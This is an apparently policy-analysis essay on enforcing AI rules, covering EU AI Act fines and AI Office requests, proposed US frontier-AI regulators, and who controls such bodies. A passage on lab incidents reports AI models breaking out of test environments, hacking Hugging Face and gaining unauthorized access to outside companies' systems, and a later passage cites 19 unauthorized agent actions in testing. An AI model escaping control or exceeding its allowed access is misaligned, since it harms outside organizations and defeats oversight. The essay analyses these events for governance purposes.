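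*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information or refuses access, so a developer can't lower its maximum fine by refusing to cooperate.

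A company that challenges a Commission fine normally has to pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee while the case continues. Delay is therefore much less profitable than in Ireland, where a company owes nothing until a court confirms the fine. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each formal request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period is paused during court cases.

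### The first four months

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It has used only the first of the three so far:

- **24 August:** The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports. Some questions concerned safety and others copyright.
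- **11 September:** A Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" it could recall models, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.
- **October:** Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).
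- **November:** The Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports.

The Commission had not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine by late November. It is too early to call this weak enforcement. In its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took two years from opening the case in December 2023 to fine X €120 million. Still, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has criticized enforcement of the AI Act as inadequate.

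Staffing is one likely constraint. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a request (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The campaign group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030. The office can also call on a panel of 60 outside experts and has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, so it depends less on what managers choose to report.

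### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Google then disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

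The EU AI Act should help to prevent incidents in which models escape during testing, but it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the open question as whether the Act covers these escapes. The Commission probably has a stronger case if the company already sold the same model in Europe. If the model was unreleased, the developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply, even though the model had caused real damage.

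The exemption made sense when a model under test could not affect anyone outside the laboratory, but much less so for agents with internet access. A better rule would end the exemption as soon as a test affects a system or person outside the company, and require the developer to tell the regulator at once. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

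### Pressure from Washington and from companies

The US government has opposed European technology rules for years. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Donald Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human survival a "hoax".

In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X, the US State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. The dispute was about online platforms, but the Commission also enforces the AI Act, and any commissioner who votes to fine an American AI developer now knows that they could face similar treatment.

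It is hard to tell how much this has affected AI enforcement. Uuk summarises *New York Times* reporting that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and her colleagues had not decided whether to toughen regulation, partly because acting alone might cause economic and geopolitical harm. Politicians can legitimately consider that risk, but if it also influences whether a particular company is fined, the company's best defence may be support from the US government.

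Some of the strongest corporate pressure came from inside Europe. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on key parts of the Act. The same month, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act.

### The simplification package

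In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act, and they took effect on 27 July 2026. The main change delays the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now start in August 2028. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it.

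The package weakened parts of the law but kept or strengthened others. It kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and it banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. It also expanded the AI Office's role, which now includes supervising most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. The office can carry out on-site inspections for these systems.

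The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes part of the compliance burden to late technical standards and to countries' delays in setting up enforcement systems. Governments that missed their deadlines therefore helped create the case for delaying the rules. A future law could avoid this by letting the AI Office enforce the rules in any country that does not appoint a regulator on time.

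The preamble also says that the Commission should give the AI Office adequate staff and money, but it names no figure.

### National authorities

National authorities enforce the Act for most other AI systems. Article 70 requires them to act "independently, impartially and without bias" and requires each country to give them adequate resources. It sets no minimum term for an authority's head and no limit on dismissal, so it falls well short of the "complete independence" that the EU demands of data protection authorities. A country can put its AI regulator inside a ministry, and Spain has attached its new AI supervisory agency to the ministry responsible for digital policy.

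The exception is high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, where each country must choose as regulator its data protection authority or a body whose independence is equally protected. The EU therefore requires the strongest independence where the regulator has to check the state. This part of the Act will have little effect until December 2027, because the simplification package delayed the high-risk rules.

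EU countries have been slow to comply with even their basic duties. They had to name a single contact point for their AI regulators by August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Governments can avoid oversight by failing to appoint a regulator as well as by capturing one.

### Acting against governments

None of these bodies has much power over a national government, for two main reasons.

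The EU AI Act does not apply to AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a surveillance tool that the police also use to investigate ordinary crime should still fall under the Act. But a regulator may struggle to find out how an intelligence service uses a tool, and the government will usually be the first to decide what counts as national security.

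Each country also decides whether its regulator can fine public bodies. If it exempts them, as Germany mostly does under data protection law, the regulator would have to rely on orders, which the courts might not uphold.

EU institutions have their own watchdog, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which can fine them up to €1.5 million for using a banned form of AI and up to €750,000 for most other violations. These sums are tiny for an institution such as the Commission, but the Supervisor has shown some willingness to confront it. In March 2024 the Supervisor found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules and ordered it to stop some data transfers. The Commission sued, but it also changed its arrangements with Microsoft, and the Supervisor closed the case in July 2025.

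That case concerned privacy law, not the AI Act, and involved no fine. Still, the Supervisor could act against the Commission partly because the Commission could not fire the person in charge. The AI Office could hardly do the same, since its staff would be investigating their own employer.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined how jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU, govern general-purpose AI in four areas: risk assessment, model evaluation, bans on dangerous uses or abilities, and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had rules or guidance in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

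About four in five of the public bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Almost none of the bodies that evaluated models had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

These countries still have some influence, because a privacy or consumer regulator with an old mandate can have strong powers. Italy's privacy regulator, for example, made OpenAI change ChatGPT. But these powers mostly cover how companies use AI. A regulator that can only punish harmful uses has to wait until somebody has caused harm, which it may be able to prevent if it can also test the model.

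### What safety institutes can do with voluntary access

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry and relies on agreements with developers to test models before release. If developers give it good access, it can find dangerous abilities they missed, tell them how to fix their safeguards, and warn ministers about coming risks. It also gives the government technical staff who understand the newest models. The Federal Aviation Administration often lacked comparable expertise in its dealings with Boeing.

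The institute publishes findings that are uncomfortable for developers. In July 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real systems or people in 19 cases across ten rounds of testing. The institute ran the tests itself, so no company could have kept the results secret.

A developer can take away much of this by refusing access. The institute could still test the public version of a model, but only after release and with the company's safeguards switched on. It would not see earlier versions or internal incident records, and it could not remove the safeguards to find out what the model would do if someone stole it. The refusal may not become public, because an institute that complains about one developer risks losing the cooperation of the others.

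The British and American AI safety institutes also depend heavily on the government of the day. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The new names don't prove that the work changed, but either government could redirect its institute's research just as easily, because no statute protects it.

### Should the same body test and punish?

The best argument for keeping evaluators separate from enforcers is that people speak more freely to someone who can't punish them. If both work for the same office, an engineer who tells an evaluator about a worrying test result could be giving the regulator evidence for a fine, so the company's lawyers will probably want to approve every answer.

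American aviation separates the two jobs for this reason. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration to use their reports only for safety. The accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft either. A separate evaluator can also report a regulator's mistakes, as the board did after the door-plug accident, whereas the AI Office would find it much harder to publish a report on its own.

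However, a company with something serious to hide has the most reason to refuse a voluntary test. The aviation example supports this point too, because the Safety Board can issue subpoenas and the Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days. Evaluators therefore need a legal right of access and a regulator that has to respond to their findings, but they don't need the power to punish.

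An AI law could follow the same pattern. A testing institute with its own head and budget would evaluate models, and a separate regulator would fine any developer that refused access. The regulator would have to publish a response to each serious finding within a fixed time. The law could keep engineers' confidential reports of near misses out of fine proceedings unless the company had deliberately hidden the problem.

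The EU already has part of this, since refusing access can lead to a fine and the Commission can appoint outside experts. But the Commission chooses the experts and decides what to do with their findings. If it wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington, it could choose never to order the evaluation.

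## Proposals in 2026 for a US frontier AI regulator

The United States has a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but no law like the EU's AI Act. Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan that relies on internal controls and independent audits. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

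The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force that set the deadlines, is the Director of National Intelligence, so the president can fire him at will.

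Members of Congress, Anthropic, the head of Google DeepMind and several outside experts have proposed firmer oversight. None of their plans had become law by early December.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, with two more members from each party. The bill covers catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

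Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would be a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists this official's duties as writing rules, receiving incident reports and licensing private evaluators. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the definitions creates the office. That line lets the Commerce Secretary choose the under secretary and mentions no Senate vote, term or limit on removal. The under secretary who runs export controls in the same department needs Senate confirmation.

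Fees from developers would pay only for a register of the companies and their owners. Congress would have to appropriate the rest of the money.

Private evaluators would do most of the checking. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one that the under secretary had licensed. The process has four steps:

1. The developer gives the evaluator unredacted records and access to its staff and systems.
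2. At least every six months, the evaluator sends a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften the findings first.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the evaluator has another seven to judge whether the fixes are good enough.
4. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

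The developer still chooses and pays its evaluator, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did. The bill tries to counter this by requiring the under secretary to revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. A lenient evaluator therefore risks its licence, but only if somebody discovers the failure and the under secretary is willing to act.

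The under secretary couldn't fine anyone. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, would have to sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million, whereas the EU could fine Google's parent company more than $9 billion.

Only the Commerce Secretary could halt a model, and the secretary would not need the under secretary's agreement. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

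The bill has two large gaps. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the regulator would have little authority over how the government uses AI. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill also lacks the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft from June. An employee could report an incident to the under secretary in confidence and still lose their job if the company found out.

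LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, with no further action by early September. Trahan has since published a revised version without Obernolte as a sponsor. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its current session on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

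Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of a rival House bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. The bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could still pass stricter laws. The sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the text.

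*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Trahan's revised bill and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have.

Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act would give the government the most access. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

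This would remove the client's power over its evaluator, but the Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to block a release. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. That would give companies a strong reason to cooperate and to stay on good terms with whoever grants the licence.

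### What Anthropic has asked for

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

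The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act before a judge reviews the decision, while Anthropic's draft would require the secretary to go to court first. Anthropic's approach is good protection against a secretary who wants to punish a company for political reasons. However, it does nothing about a secretary who never goes to court because the company is a friend of the president, and it delays action in a real emergency.

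Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His proposal includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

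Sacks has a point that the leading companies can best afford to comply with heavy rules, and Stigler would have been suspicious for the same reason. But a waiting period would slow those companies most. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a company's support for a rule is not evidence that the rule harms the public.

### Sunstein's commission

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who reviewed federal regulations for the Obama White House, prefers a commission. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) suggests five members, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. The commission could investigate, demand reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders, subject to court review. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license models and whether AI companies should pay for it.

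Sunstein thinks there is a good argument for making the commission independent, but that Congress probably can't do so after *Slaughter*. He suggests that the president could publicly promise to fire members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, although breaking it might be embarrassing. Nixon had Archibald Cox fired even though Cox had a firmer promise, set out in a published regulation.

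Sunstein describes his notes as tentative. They are a blog post from September, and no member of Congress has turned them into a bill.

### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under government supervision.

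A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join FINRA and pay dues, which depend on its revenue, staff and trading. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, and member firms elect seven of the industry governors. FINRA can fine or expel firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

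FINRA chooses its own board and sets its own budget, unlike the PCAOB, which inspects auditors. The SEC can remove a FINRA governor only after a hearing, and only for reasons such as wilfully breaking the law or failing, without a good excuse, to enforce the rules.

FINRA's record is mixed. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million. But its own 2009 review found that its predecessor had received credible warnings about the fraudster Allen Stanford from at least five sources, years before his scheme collapsed. The SEC, a government agency, had missed warnings about Stanford too, so the case is not good evidence that self-regulation caused the failure.

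Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and later required for any model released in the United States. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The administration has since settled for the voluntary accord.

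Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept the FINRA model as reasonable but raise five problems in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*:

- Industry funding creates the same conflict of interest that discredited the rating agencies in 2008. A public majority on the board may not cure it, because those members can acquire conflicts of their own.
- The body's findings could be national security secrets, and its early access to every company's models would make it a prime target for spies.
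- Other governments may not trust a body that American companies pay for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- Companies now decide, release by release, what evaluators can see, and most of the people able to test these models work in the private sector.
- There is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate soon goes out of date if the model keeps changing.

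Having few members is another difficulty. FINRA has thousands, so it can offend any one of them without risking much of its income. If the six companies in the White House accord paid equal dues, each would supply about 17% of the regulator's budget, which is above the usual limits on an auditor's income from one client.

Nguyen and colleagues would separate three jobs from the start. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would take no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons. A separate organisation with its own finances would carry out evaluations.

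This is a sensible way to use the industry's money without letting the industry buy the standards it wants. Neutral money is hard to find, though. The White House can hold up funding from Congress, as it did with the inspectors general's council.

### How the designs compare

| Rule | FRONTIER Act, July text | SAFE AI Act | Sunstein's commission | FINRA-style body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Commerce Secretary chooses the under secretary | President nominates the Commerce Secretary and the Senate confirms | Five members, method not specified | Its own board, with a public majority |
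| Term | None | None for the secretary | Not specified | Three years at FINRA |
| Funding | Fees for the register, and Congress for the rest | Not in the sponsors' announcement | Possibly AI companies | Members' dues |
| Removal | At will | At will | At will, probably | For cause, if the board stays private |
| Access | Private evaluators see everything they reasonably need | Government evaluators work inside companies | Power to investigate and demand reports | Up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first |
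| Power to punish | Attorneys general sue for penalties, and the secretary halts models | Civil penalties, and the secretary blocks releases | Civil penalties and emergency orders | Eventually, exclusion from the US market |

The bodies proposed in the SAFE AI Act and by Sunstein would have strong powers, but the president could fire their heads. The FINRA-style body would have better protection from the president but weaker access. Under Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan, the president could also dismiss any federal official who decided whether to go to court or block a training run.

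### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The federal government buys AI from the same companies it would regulate, and in 2026 it was fighting one of them in court. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

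The government has a serious argument that elected officials and commanders should decide how the military fights, and that they can't rely on a tool that its supplier might alter during an operation. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

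Anthropic says that it asked for terms in a contract and that the government punished it for its views. In August, a federal court in California agreed about a parallel designation under a different law, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the other case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

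Whichever court is right, the dispute shows that a company would find it hard to treat the regulator as neutral. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, reports that Anthropic kept its most capable model from general release in April and widened access in July only after the federal government approved this (Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). Anthropic therefore needed approval from one part of the government while fighting another. It also signed the White House accord four days after losing in the appeals court.

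There is no evidence that officials linked these matters. But a president who can fire both the defence secretary and the AI regulator could link them, and a company deciding whether to disagree publicly would have to consider that risk. Combining these roles could also make the government too lenient, because it would be reluctant to halt a model that its own agencies depend on.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for anyone in the executive, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt to restrict a model on that ground. This would not have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon gave a different reason.

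### Private standards instead of an agency

Gadinis concludes that a federal AI regulator can't be credible. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and Gadinis takes the post as a warning about who would control any new agency. He applies this to the Treasury's version of FINRA too, which he says answers to a Treasury official.

He would rather have a private board write the standards and private auditors check that companies follow them. He argues that companies already publish safety frameworks and test results, but that no independent party confirms they did what they described.

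His model is accounting, whose professional bodies set up an international committee in 1973 to write accounting standards. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until it changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. The new board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

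One objection to a private body is that it would avoid White House control by depending on industry. In a September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause said technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules". The coalition wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that there is no independent market of AI auditors yet, so the government would have to do the auditing first and could hand it over later.

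The history of accounting supports both sides. A private board can resist a president but still give way to an industry with support in Congress. In 1993 the US accounting standards board, FASB, proposed that companies count employees' stock options as an expense. Companies lobbied hard against the plan, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution opposing it, and the board backed down. FASB adopted the rule only in 2004, after Enron's collapse.

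Accounting standards bind American companies partly because the SEC makes listed companies follow them. Private AI standards would need a similar enforcer, and if that enforcer is a federal agency, the president controls it. Gadinis's plan could still keep the president from quietly rewriting the standards, but it could not make a reluctant agency enforce them.

### Would an independent agency block useful technology?

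Critics of strong regulators usually point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress created it in 1974 to separate nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power, and gave it five commissioners who serve five-year terms and can be removed only for cause. The commission opened in 1975, and no reactor that applied for its first permit after that started operating until 2023. Companies also pay for its reviews by the hour, so a slow review costs the applicant and not the commission. An AI agency like this might hold back a model that could speed up medical research, and most voters would not know about the lost benefit.

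The commission's reviews were expensive. The reactor company NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its application for a small reactor, and the approval process took about six years. The commission certified the design in January 2023, but NuScale's first customers cancelled their plant that November because its costs had risen. In South Carolina, utilities spent about $9 billion on two reactors and abandoned them in 2017, five years after the commission had licensed them.

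Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that the cost of reactor containment buildings had more than doubled since 1976, only partly because of safety rules. They also found that construction workers were far less productive than the industry had expected. Regulation is part of the reason America lacks new reactors, but probably not most of it.

Protection from dismissal is also unlikely to have made the commission cautious. The president can fire the head of the Food and Drug Administration at will, and people make the same complaint about its drug approvals. An official who approves a dangerous product gets the blame, while few people notice when a useful product arrives late. This gives officials a reason to be cautious whether or not the president can fire them, and protection might even make it easier for them to take reasonable risks.

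Protection makes an overcautious agency harder to correct. Congress did not tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily until 2024. In 2025, Trump ordered the commission to set 18-month deadlines for decisions on new reactors and fired one of its commissioners without giving a cause.

An AI law could directly address excessive caution by the regulator. The test in the FRONTIER Act is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and orders under the Act lapse unless the secretary renews them. Sunstein's proposed commission would generally weigh costs and benefits. The objection that a regulator would be too cautious is strongest against the MONITOR Act, because under a licensing system a slow regulator can block a product by doing nothing. A deadline would help, but the law would have to specify whether a missed deadline means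 approval or refusal.

### Which designs are lawful now

The three bills that put a regulator in the Commerce Department don't conflict with *Slaughter*, assuming their final texts don't restrict the president's power to remove officials. Sunstein's commission is lawful on the same condition. Congress could still give the commission's members fixed terms, but the president could end them early.

A FINRA-style body can probably protect its governors from presidential control if it remains private. If the president or an agency appointed the governors, courts would probably treat them as government officials, as the Supreme Court treated the PCAOB's members in 2010.

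A private body can't make the final decision, however. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A ban on a model by an AI standards body would likely need the same kind of review, by officials whom the president can fire. The president could then protect a favoured developer by having those officials overturn the ban, although the body's findings would already exist and might be public.

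*Slaughter* affects state attorneys general less than any other enforcers, because the president can't fire them and most are elected. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets them sue AI developers for penalties, but if the US Attorney General sues over the same violations, the state's case has to stop. It can restart only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A president who wanted to protect a developer could have the Attorney General sue first and settle for a small sum. Congress could close this loophole by letting the state's case continue, or by requiring a judge to hear the state's objections before approving a settlement.
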